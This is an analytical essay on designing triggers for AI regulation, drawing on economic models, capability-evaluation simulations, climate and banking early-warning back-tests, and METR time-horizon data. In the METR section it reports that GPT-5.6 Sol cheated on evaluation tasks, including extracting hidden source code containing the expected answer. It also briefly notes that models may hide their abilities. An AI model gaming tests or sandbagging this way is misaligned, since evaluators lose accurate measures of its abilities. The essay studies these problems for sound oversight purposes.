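Now suppose that tests in six months will show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that waiting gives up a fifth of the benefit. If the developer waits and then publishes only a harmless model, it gains 0.79 on average. Publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting is better because the developer can use the later evidence. If the developer instead offered the model through its own servers and could withdraw it after at most 2 units of harm, releasing it now would gain 0.97 on average, which is better than waiting.

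Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974, in the context of building on wild land, that someone who expects to learn more should give extra weight to the choice that keeps both options open, even if they are not risk-averse. This extra weight is called *option value*.

Option value can also favour waiting before regulating, because some safeguards require irreversible spending. Suppose a tenth of models are dangerous, failing to guard against a dangerous model loses 50 units, and the safeguards are secure buildings that cost 4 units even if the model is safe. Building now loses 4 and never building loses 5 on average, so a regulator who expects no further evidence should build. If conclusive evidence will arrive in a year, and only a tenth of the dangerous models would do their harm before the buildings could be ready, a regulator who waits and builds only if the model proves dangerous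 loses 0.86 on average.

In this example, waiting is better unless at least 78% of the dangerous models would do their harm too early for a delayed response to prevent it. The case for delay is weaker in practice because real evidence is rarely conclusive and a long construction time raises that share. Irreversibility can favor either acting early or waiting, depending on whether the irreversible harm or the unrecoverable spending is larger, and on how soon good evidence will come.

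Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) asked whether expecting better science is in itself a reason for more prevention today. They found that the answer depends on society's attitude to risk. Learning later lets society correct mistakes, which is a reason both to take more risk now and to keep options open.

### Economic models of learning about AI harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster"), and the damage then grows with the technology's power. Some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident society becomes that none will.

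The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up later. Faster technical progress calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large, because the damage also grows faster and a short delay matters little when future output is so valuable. It calls for faster adoption if the damage is small relative to the benefits. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, and a regulator can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

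In their numerical example, a disaster is 20% likely and would take an average of 20 years to appear, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, so the direction of the result is more credible than the dates. The two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and in the first case the new one is only 27% better after 40 years. The model also assumes slow learning, since 20 years without a disaster reduce its probability only from 20% to about 8%.

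The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In his two-period model, a regulator may learn either from laboratory tests, which need only time, or from real use, which reveals harm more reliably as more people adopt the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period.

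| How the regulator learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even with no chance to learn whether it is harmful. Suppose the technology brings 1 unit of benefit per period and does 5 units of damage per period if it is harmful. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 20%. If use reveals the harm and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to 32%. The formula printed in the 2024 draft would give a higher figure, but the draft's own payoffs give 32%. If nobody can reverse adoption, full adoption is best only below about 12%, and a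 limited trial is best from there to about 23%.

A trigger that keeps a model out of use can also delay the evidence that would justify lifting the restriction. This argument works for harms that appear early and on a small scale. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. It works poorly for a pandemic weapon, because the first clear sign from real use could be the catastrophe itself. For such a weapon, the regulator has to rely on tests, and Gans points out that tests predict real effects less well when those effects depend on how people respond to the technology.

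*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology over time and cannot scale it back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares relatively more about the gains than the harm to society. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and moves the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee across every way the firm might learn and every preference the model allows. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to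 replace.

The proof's main idea is that a firm inclined to take more risk than society would like goes slower than the limit only when it sees a good reason to keep its options open. Society shares that reason, so it benefits from the caution too. The guarantee does not protect against the regulator's mistakes about how harmful the technology could be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

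### When waiting helps only if research succeeds

A pause gives time to learn whether a danger is real, and developers can also use that time to reduce the danger. How much this helps depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of delay without knowing how productive that research is.

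Its scenario covers an 18-month period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during this period is 75%. The risk limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. Most of these numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than estimates from data.

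The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity the scenario assumes, or about 17 months in total. Development can last at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the task takes more than 30 months and no rule can meet both promises.

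The paper proposes that a company first spend up to a year on safety research alone and then repeat its normal development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company needs only an eighth of its computers for development instead of half. This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. If the regulator can rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed, 7.5 months of it is enough, and customers lose 4.1%.

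A month of research removes a share of the danger still ahead, so the value of pausing for one more month is the danger removed minus the danger of running the current model for that month. In the scenario, this value is highest at the start and turns negative near month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little future danger remains to reduce. A trigger that waits for strong evidence could therefore fire so late that a pause would raise the risk.

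Pausing later can be better if research on stronger models is more productive and early findings lose their relevance. In the scenario, if research productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge loses its relevance, the best time to start a year-long pause is about month 9. Starting then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting immediately.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. But a year-long pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous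 stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins in about month 13 or later. The benefit of the early pause would shrink or disappear if moving faster made each step disproportionately more dangerous.

Under a risk limit, less productive research lengthens the delay to development instead. The delay is a year if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore very valuable, because that productivity determines whether a regulator can keep both promises and how much customers have to give up for them.

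## Simulated triggers and tests against past crises

The calculations so far use invented figures for how well a test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Researchers can try out a trigger without waiting for a disaster, either by simulating a world in which they know when the danger arrives or by back-testing the trigger, which means applying it to old records and counting the past crises it would have caught.

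### A model of testing for dangerous capabilities

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* simulates evaluators who use imperfect tests to track a growing danger. It puts all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10, so evaluators can order their tests by severity. The tests at each level have a *sensitivity*, the rate at which they reveal an ability the AI model has. The evaluators' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test has revealed. Tests never reveal an ability the model lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

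Suppose the true danger has passed the threshold. Every level beyond it contains more tests that could reveal the crossing, and each one removes a share of the remaining chance that nobody notices. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the probability that the evaluators have noticed by the time the danger reaches level *y* is

1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*))

where *y*\* is the threshold. If the sensitivity varies, the area under the sensitivity curve between the two levels replaces *k*(*y* − *y*\*). With constant sensitivity, the estimate soon settles at about 1/*k* levels below the truth.

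The paper compares strong and weak testing when the danger rises one level per time step. Its results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, falling to 0.1 where testing is very weak. The threshold is level 5 except in the last row.

| Testing | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay when evaluators notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
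| Strong up to level 6, very weak above it | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above it | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Threshold placed where testing is very weak | over 80% | about 1 step |

The average delay is misleading because it leaves out crossings that nobody notices. Weak testing that collapses above level 6 has a shorter average delay than testing that is weak at every level, but it misses four times as many crossings.

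The paper identifies two kinds of failure. In the first, evaluators underestimate the danger. If they have few tests for severe dangers, their estimate can stay close to the truth for a long time and then suddenly fall far behind. In the second, they are late to detect that the danger has crossed the threshold, because they put most of their tests below the threshold and few above it. If they instead put most of their tests far above it, they notice the crossing about one step later and never see the danger approaching.

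Competition can cause both failures. In one simulation, developers spend less on new tests as the commercial rewards grow. The estimate of danger becomes more accurate at first, because the early tests still cover current models, but falls far below the true level just past the threshold. A regulator who relied on the good early record would be overconfident when the danger arrived. If measured danger levels off while spending on tests falls, the regulator also cannot tell whether progress has slowed or the tests have got worse.

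The formula also gives the buffer needed for imperfect tests. To be 90% sure of noticing before the danger reaches level 5, evaluators have to place the trigger 1.15 levels below that level if their tests are strong, and 4.6 levels below it, almost at the bottom of the scale, if their tests are weak. The buffer for response time is added to this.

However, the model cannot show where the best threshold lies, because its tests never raise a false alarm. Lowering the threshold therefore always helps in the model. The paper leaves false alarms for later work.

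### When the testing budget runs short

Bova (2025), who co-wrote the earlier model, replaced the invented sensitivities with data in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. The paper used METR's measurements of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months. Bova extended the trend from 2025 to 2030, with a new model every three months, and set the threshold at 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 12 days of continuous work or seven 40-hour weeks.

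In this simulation, a full evaluation ranges from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run, so the hardest tasks use most of the budget. When evaluators cannot afford the full set, they drop the hardest tasks first.

Bova compared two ways to score the results. The *logistic estimate*, which METR uses, fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The *weighted score* adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. Bova thinks the weighted score reasonably represents evaluators' common practice of setting a threshold as a share of tasks solved.

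The logistic estimate detected the crossing at the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late and was increasingly likely not to detect it before 2030.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the evaluators have tasks of seven lengths, each twice as long as the last, from an eighth of the model's time horizon to eight times it. The model's success rate falls from 90% on the shortest task to 10% on the longest. The evaluators weight each task by the number of times one second must double to reach its length. The longest task uses half the budget, so they have to drop it if the budget is halved.

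| Budget | Longest task left, relative to time horizon | Score of a model at the threshold | Further growth before the trigger fires | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 times | 66.0 | none | none |
| 50% | 4 times | 63.7 | 1.6-fold | 5 months |
| 12% | equal | 52.8 | 24-fold | 32 months |

Dropping tasks removes points that the model would have earned, so the model has to become much more capable before it reaches the old score of 66. The logistic estimate avoids this problem because, even with 12% of the budget, a model at the threshold still completes half of the longest remaining tasks, and the fitted curve gives the right time horizon.

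This result partly follows from how Bova built the simulation. He generated the simulated models' successes and failures from the same S-shaped curve that the estimator fits. He also gave every curve the same steepness, although he found that steepness varied a lot in METR's data. A real model might handle day-long tasks well and fail at month-long ones for a reason that no short task reveals. The simulation is still a good reason to prefer the fitted curve to a weighted score, but it does little to show that evaluators can leave out hard tasks.

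### Faster and slower growth

The seven-month doubling time now looks too long. In January 2026, METR's update *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a little over four months. But growth could also slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as depending on computing power and on better algorithms, which require computing power for experiments. In this model, if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too, so a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. The paper excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through software alone.

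The table applies these rates to Bova's threshold, assuming a time horizon of one hour at the start of 2025. The dates extend a trend and are not forecasts.

| Doubling time | Model crosses the threshold | Yearly rise in the cost of a full evaluation | Delay with a weighted score and 12% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | mid-2034 | 1.8-fold | 64 months |
| 7 months | late 2029 | 3.3-fold | 32 months |
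| 4 months | late 2027 | 8-fold | 18 months |
| 89 days | end of 2026 | 17-fold | 13 months |

At the original growth rate, the model crosses the threshold so late that a 32-month delay before the trigger fires would end after 2030. Some of the crossings that Bova counts as never detected might therefore be detected, though late, in a longer simulation. Faster growth shortens the delay, but the model is still 24 times past the threshold when the trigger fires, and the safeguards take just as long to build.

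Faster growth also makes a fixed budget inadequate sooner. Bova sets the budget as a share of the full cost, so it rises as the models improve. If the budget were fixed instead and the time horizon doubled every four months, money that covered the full evaluation one year would cover an eighth of it the next.

Some dangers develop too fast for any threshold to help. In simulations of a sudden, irreversible jump, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) found the same probability of catastrophe whatever the threshold, the number of monitors, their authority or how often they took readings. Only measures taken beforehand changed that probability. *CENTRY* (2026) proves an upper limit on the average delay before a running estimate of risk reaches its threshold, but only for a lasting rise in risk.

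### Signals of a changing climate

Climate planners face the same problem over decades. They have a better basis for simulation than AI regulators do because they can use physical models and long records to generate thousands of possible futures. They can then count how often a signal comes too early or too late.

Suppose a coastal town will have to move or rebuild once floods of a size that now has a 1% chance of happening each year come five times in ten years. Such floods are too rare to give much warning, so the town can count smaller ones. It could set its trigger at five floods in ten years of a size that now has a 5% yearly chance, and its early signal at five in ten years of a size that now has an 18% yearly chance. Across six New Zealand sites and several projections of sea-level rise, the median start of the ten-year window is 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and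 2054 for the point at which a town would have to move or rebuild.

These dates are very uncertain. Planners can have about 80% confidence that the early signal will precede the harmful point, but only about 50% confidence that the trigger will. A trigger set so that it almost certainly comes in time may come decades too early. The same settings also fail elsewhere. In Cabo San Lucas and Zanzibar, where tides rather than storms cause most high water, the early signals are already occurring and leave little time to act. In Galveston and Cuxhaven, where storm surges dominate, the signals come much later and overlap more with the harmful point.

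*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes a formal test for trends used by the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and droughts. The programme's analysts generated many artificial weather records, some with today's climate and some with 4°C of warming by 2100. For each year, they calculated whether a statistical test would find a significant difference between the two. In half of the warming records, the test detected a change in the yearly shortage of rain, at the 5% level, between about 2025 and 2035. It detected a change in average summer river flow between about 2035 and 2045, and in sea level on average before 2035.

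A signal in 2035 to 2045 would be too late for many flood defences, which can take 20 to 30 years to build. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the significance level based on the consequences of a false or missed signal. They suggest treating a result below 5% as a strong signal, 5% to 15% as moderate and 15% to 25% as weak. A weak signal is enough to begin studies and preparations, but a large investment needs a stronger one unless the work takes decades and delay has become too risky. These levels describe how unusual the data would be without climate change, not how probable climate change is. If a planner repeats the test every year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than 5%.

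Choosing an indicator also involves a trade-off. Indicators near the cause, such as global sea level, are less noisy and give earlier signals. Officials and the public find indicators of damage, such as flood losses, more convincing, but many other things affect these indicators, and the worst events are too rare to show a trend. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend monitoring several indicators together and correcting for the overlap between them.

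### Back-tests on banking crises

Banking crises are the closest thing to a real test of policy triggers. They are rare and very costly, protective measures take time, and enough crises have occurred to test triggers against. Most back-tests follow a method that Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart published in 1999. The researcher picks an indicator, such as credit growth, and a threshold. When the indicator crosses the threshold, the alarm is correct if a crisis follows within a set period and false if none does.

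Choosing the threshold that minimises the *noise-to-signal ratio*, the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, can give a very bad result. For the test with a separation of 2, the ratio is 0.46 at the loss-minimising threshold of 0.14, 0.19 at a threshold of 1, and 0.008 at a threshold of 3. The ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises, although a trigger set at 3 misses 84% of dangerous models and loses 4.2 units per model, nearly as much as never firing.

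Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, ranked indicators by the policymaker's loss instead. They used data for 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 and tried to predict which booms in asset prices would end in serious economic damage. Their loss function is

θ × (miss rate) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the policymaker gives to missed crises. Their measure of an indicator's *usefulness* is the loss from the better of two simple policies, always acting or never acting, minus the loss from following the indicator. This is the value of information, on a different scale.

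Applying the formula to the test with a separation of 2 shows how far preferences move the threshold.

| Weight on misses (θ) | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.69 | 62% | 5% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 95% | 38% | 0.09 |

The same indicator is nearly four times as useful to a policymaker with balanced weights as to one who cares mostly about one type of error, because the second policymaker can do fairly well with a fixed policy. Balanced weights still count one miss more heavily than one false alarm, because the formula weights the two error *rates* and harmless periods are much more common than dangerous ones. If a tenth of periods precede a crisis, a θ of 0.5 makes one miss count as much as nine false alarms.

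### Indicators that warn in time

In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked what an early warning indicator (EWI) must do to be useful to officials. They have in mind officials who would respond with a capital buffer, meaning funds that banks must build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones.

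They set the threshold by the same tangent rule on the trade-off curve. Because the buffer prevents only a share of the damage, the loss ratio is the buffer's net benefit (the damage it prevents minus its cost) divided by its cost. If a crisis costs 50 times as much as the buffer, the loss ratio is 24 when the buffer prevents half the damage and 9 when it prevents a fifth. A trigger that always fires amounts to a minimum capital requirement.

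Officials don't know how costly missed crises and false alarms are. Drehmann found in an earlier simulation that realistic values could justify almost any preference, including caring almost exclusively about one of the two errors. He and Juselius therefore compared indicators by the area under the trade-off curve, which doesn't require knowing how the two costs compare. This avoids an arbitrary choice but can hide differences that matter. For example, an indicator that catches 60% of crises with no false alarms and does no better than chance on the rest has an area of 80%, and so does one that catches every crisis but also fires in 40% of quiet periods. Suppose one case in ten is a crisis and a missed crisis costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as one unit, the second indicator loses 0.36 units per case, and the first loses 0.90, no better than always firing. If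 the two errors cost the same, the first is better.

Drehmann and Juselius were mainly concerned with timing. They wanted a signal at least a year before a crisis, and ideally a year and a half to two years before, because banks get a year to meet a higher buffer requirement, data arrive late, and officials usually watch a trend for some time before they act. A buffer imposed just before a crisis can make things worse, because banks that are short of capital cut their lending as the economy weakens.

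They also ruled out signals more than five years ahead. People make money in a boom and resent attempts to restrain it, so a warning that comes too early attracts criticism that can weaken the policy before the crisis comes. An indicator should also be steady, since officials cannot act on a signal that switches on and off every few months.

Researchers compared four indicators in 27 economies, using quarterly data that began in the early 1980s and covered 25 crises. They calculated the area under the curve separately for each date before a crisis.

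| Indicator | Performance |
|---|---|
| Debt service ratio: the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments | Extremely accurate in the last year before a crisis, steadily worse further ahead |
| Credit gap: how far credit, relative to national output, is above its long-term trend | Consistently good up to five years ahead |
| Property-price gap: how far property prices are above their long-term trend | Best two to three years ahead, then rapidly worse as the crisis approaches |
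| Growth in output | Unreliable |

The best indicator depends on how long the response takes. The debt service ratio would be the best choice for a measure that works within months, but the credit gap is much better for a buffer that takes two years. The property-price gap can mislead anyone who expects a signal to strengthen as danger approaches, because its warning fades shortly before the crisis. An AI regulator should likewise compare tests at the lead time its safeguards require, even if a test looks most accurate at a different lead time.

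When the two best indicators performed well, their area under the curve was close to 100%. But even with an area of 95%, nearly half of an indicator's alarms could be false. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, it could flag 85% of the years in the run-up to a crisis and 10% of other years. In 27 economies over about 30 years, 25 crises with four warning years each give roughly 100 pre-crisis years and 700 other years. The indicator would then raise 85 correct alarms and about 70 false ones.

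### How well back-tests predict the next crisis

An indicator chosen after the crises had happened will look better in a back-test than it would have looked beforehand. Drehmann and Juselius introduced the debt service ratio in 2012, after the crises in their sample had occurred. Their 25 crises also provide less evidence than 25 separate ones would, because many struck in 2007 and 2008 as part of one worldwide crisis.

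*Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (Alessi and Detken, 2011) reduced the hindsight involved in testing indicators against past crises. In a quasi-real-time test, the researcher calculates the indicator for each date using only data from earlier periods, so a trend for 1990 contains nothing from 1991. Such tests typically still use figures that statisticians revised later, and the researcher still chooses which indicators to test knowing how history went. Alessi and Detken also applied their method to the boom of the mid-2000s, but the 2009 draft of their paper came out after the financial crisis had begun.

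An indicator's usefulness can also change over time. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found that, in the more recent part of their sample, household debt and debt owed to foreign lenders predicted crises about as well as the total-credit measures that the Bank for International Settlements regularly monitors. A regulator who had chosen an indicator and threshold from the early data would have had reason to reconsider.

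### Events with no precedent

Regulators estimate a trigger's false-alarm rate from harmless cases and its hit rate from dangerous ones. If a trigger had caught 20 of 25 crises, its true hit rate would probably be between 61% and 91%. With no past crises, there is no way to estimate the hit rate from the record. If a regulator tested a trigger on 30 models that turned out to be harmless and saw no alarms, it could be fairly confident that the false-alarm rate was below 10%, but it still would not know whether the trigger would catch a dangerous model. Regulators can therefore learn from the record of AI systems that a trigger is too sensitive much sooner than they can learn that it is not sensitive enough.

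Smaller events can sometimes stand in for the missing large ones. Counting minor floods works because the same tides and rising sea cause minor and major floods, and engineers can calculate how their frequencies relate. Nobody has a comparable calculation linking small AI incidents or laboratory test scores to a catastrophe.

A successful response also distorts a trigger's record. If a regulator imposes a buffer and no crisis follows, a back-test counts the alarm as false, although the buffer may have prevented the crisis. The more often officials act on a trigger, the worse its record can look. To correct for this, researchers would need similar cases in which the alarm sounded and nobody responded, and no one should want to create such cases for a catastrophic danger.

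Simulations can include events that have never happened, but the researcher has to decide in advance how those events look to the evaluators. Failures in a simulation are therefore more informative than successes. Bova's weighted score failed in a simulated world where capabilities grew smoothly and no model hid its abilities, so it will probably do no better in a harder one. The logistic estimate succeeded in the same world, but this is weaker evidence because real capabilities may grow unevenly and real models may hide their abilities.

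If neither method can show that a signal would come in time, the regulator may have to decide without one. Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that when flood protection takes a long time to build and finishing it too late would cause great harm, waiting to detect a signal can be too risky, and planners have to decide beforehand.

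## How well AI evaluations tell dangerous models from safe ones

The running example assumed a test with a separation of 2. Nobody has published a separation for a real AI evaluation, but some evaluations come with enough statistics for a rough estimate. When the dangerous model is only moderately ahead of the harmless ones, these estimates mostly fall between 1 and 2.3.

### Noise and bias

Random error and bias can both make a score wrong, but they harm a trigger in different ways. Random error scatters scores around the true value, while bias shifts them all in the same direction.

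Random error in testing makes dangerous models harder to tell from safe ones. Suppose sloppy testing adds random error with the same standard deviation as the scores already have. The average scores of harmless and dangerous models stay 2 points apart, but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.41, so the separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1.41. Even if the regulator adjusts the threshold for the noisier scores, the expected loss rises from 0.56 to 0.76 units per model.

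Bias in the scores doesn't change how well a test separates dangerous models from safe ones, but a regulator can correct for it by moving the threshold only if the size of the bias is known. If the threshold stays at 0.14, the expected loss rises to 1.09 when every score is one point too low and to 0.73 when every score is one point too high. With a loss ratio of 50, a test that understates capability adds about three times as much expected loss as one that overstates it by the same amount.

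### The spread in METR's time horizons

METR has documented the errors in its time horizons in unusual detail. It gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It runs the model several times on each one and fits the S-shaped curve that Bova's simulation also used:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

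Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets the steepness of the curve. To find the interval around *h*, METR redraws the tasks at random many times and refits the curve each time. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) named task selection as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The table shows separations calculated from these intervals, assuming that a model becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon and that a harmless model has half that horizon. Each separation is one doubling divided by the standard deviation of the reading. That standard deviation is about a quarter of the interval's width in doublings.

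| Model | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Months of progress at a 4-month doubling time | Separation from a model half as capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75 minutes to 5.8 hours | 2.2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 15 | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 5 to 40 hours | 3.0 | 12 | 1.3 |
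| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9.8 | 39 | 0.4 |

At a separation of 1.5, with the costs and base rate of the running example, the best trigger would fire for about two thirds of models half as capable as a dangerous one. For models a quarter as capable, the separation is 2.9 and the false-alarm rate drops to about a fifth. A reading like the one for Claude Mythos Preview can therefore distinguish models eight months apart fairly well, but models four months apart poorly. These figures are approximate because the intervals are lopsided. Comparisons between two models are more precise than the table implies because both take the same tasks, but this doesn't help a trigger, which compares one model with a fixed level.

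The intervals are wide at the top because METR had few long tasks. Its suite contained nothing over 30 hours, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could then tell whether the apparent speed-up in AI progress was real or a statistical artefact.

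METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses this ceiling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and tasks that are more open-ended.

### Whether the readings are too high or too low

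The intervals in the table cover only the random variation from METR's choice of tasks, not errors that bias every measurement in the same direction.

METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are the clearest example of how much a result can depend on how evaluators score cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those runs gave 71 hours. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress. The model would fall short of a trigger set at 40 hours under METR's usual scoring but exceed it under either alternative.

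When a model cheats on a task, scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but scoring it as a success credits the model with work it never did. METR considered none of the three numbers robust.

Smaller biases come from the analysis. METR's own checks on Claude Opus 4.6, which first read about 12 hours, mostly lowered the figure:

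| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human completion times | 7.6 hours |
| Both changes | 5.3 hours |

METR estimates that only 80% of individual human attempts take a time within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the time horizon of any model that solves them. METR stresses that its adjustment for this is uncertain.

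The fitted curve can also give a model a longer time horizon for doing worse on easy tasks, which is a bad property in an indicator that triggers a policy. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the whole curve shallower and raised the model's horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9.

Other corrections go the opposite way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. It is therefore unclear whether the horizons are too high or too low overall.

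The effect of bias in measured time horizons depends on how the policy words the threshold. A bias that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out if the trigger fires when a model's horizon is four times that of an earlier model. But if the trigger fires when a model can do a month of human work, the same bias can make it fire too early or too late.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

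The differences between benchmark tasks and real work may cause a larger bias, and critics of the time horizons have mostly focused on this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI has since released from inside the company. Its coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A rough curve through the 46% and 35% figures suggests that the agents complete half of tasks that would take a person about two hours. METR's lowest estimate of this task length for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model,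 is more than five times longer.

Part of that gap has innocent explanations. METR times people with no background in a task, so a job that takes them eight hours might take an employee two. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand to the agents as the models improved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap by a different method. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index.

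For a trigger aimed at automated AI research, this bias would cause false alarms, because the models look more useful on the test than they are in the laboratory. METR's November update supports this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. For a trigger aimed at hacking, the bias may be much smaller, because breaking into a system either works or fails, as a benchmark task does.

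### Estimates of growth

An error in the growth rate is worse than an error in the level because its effect grows every month. METR's old doubling time of seven months implied a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace after the January 2026 revision at about tenfold a year, and the UK AI Security Institute's rate implies about sevenfold. A regulator who planned on the old rate would have expected a 100-fold rise to take nearly four years, but at tenfold a year it takes two.

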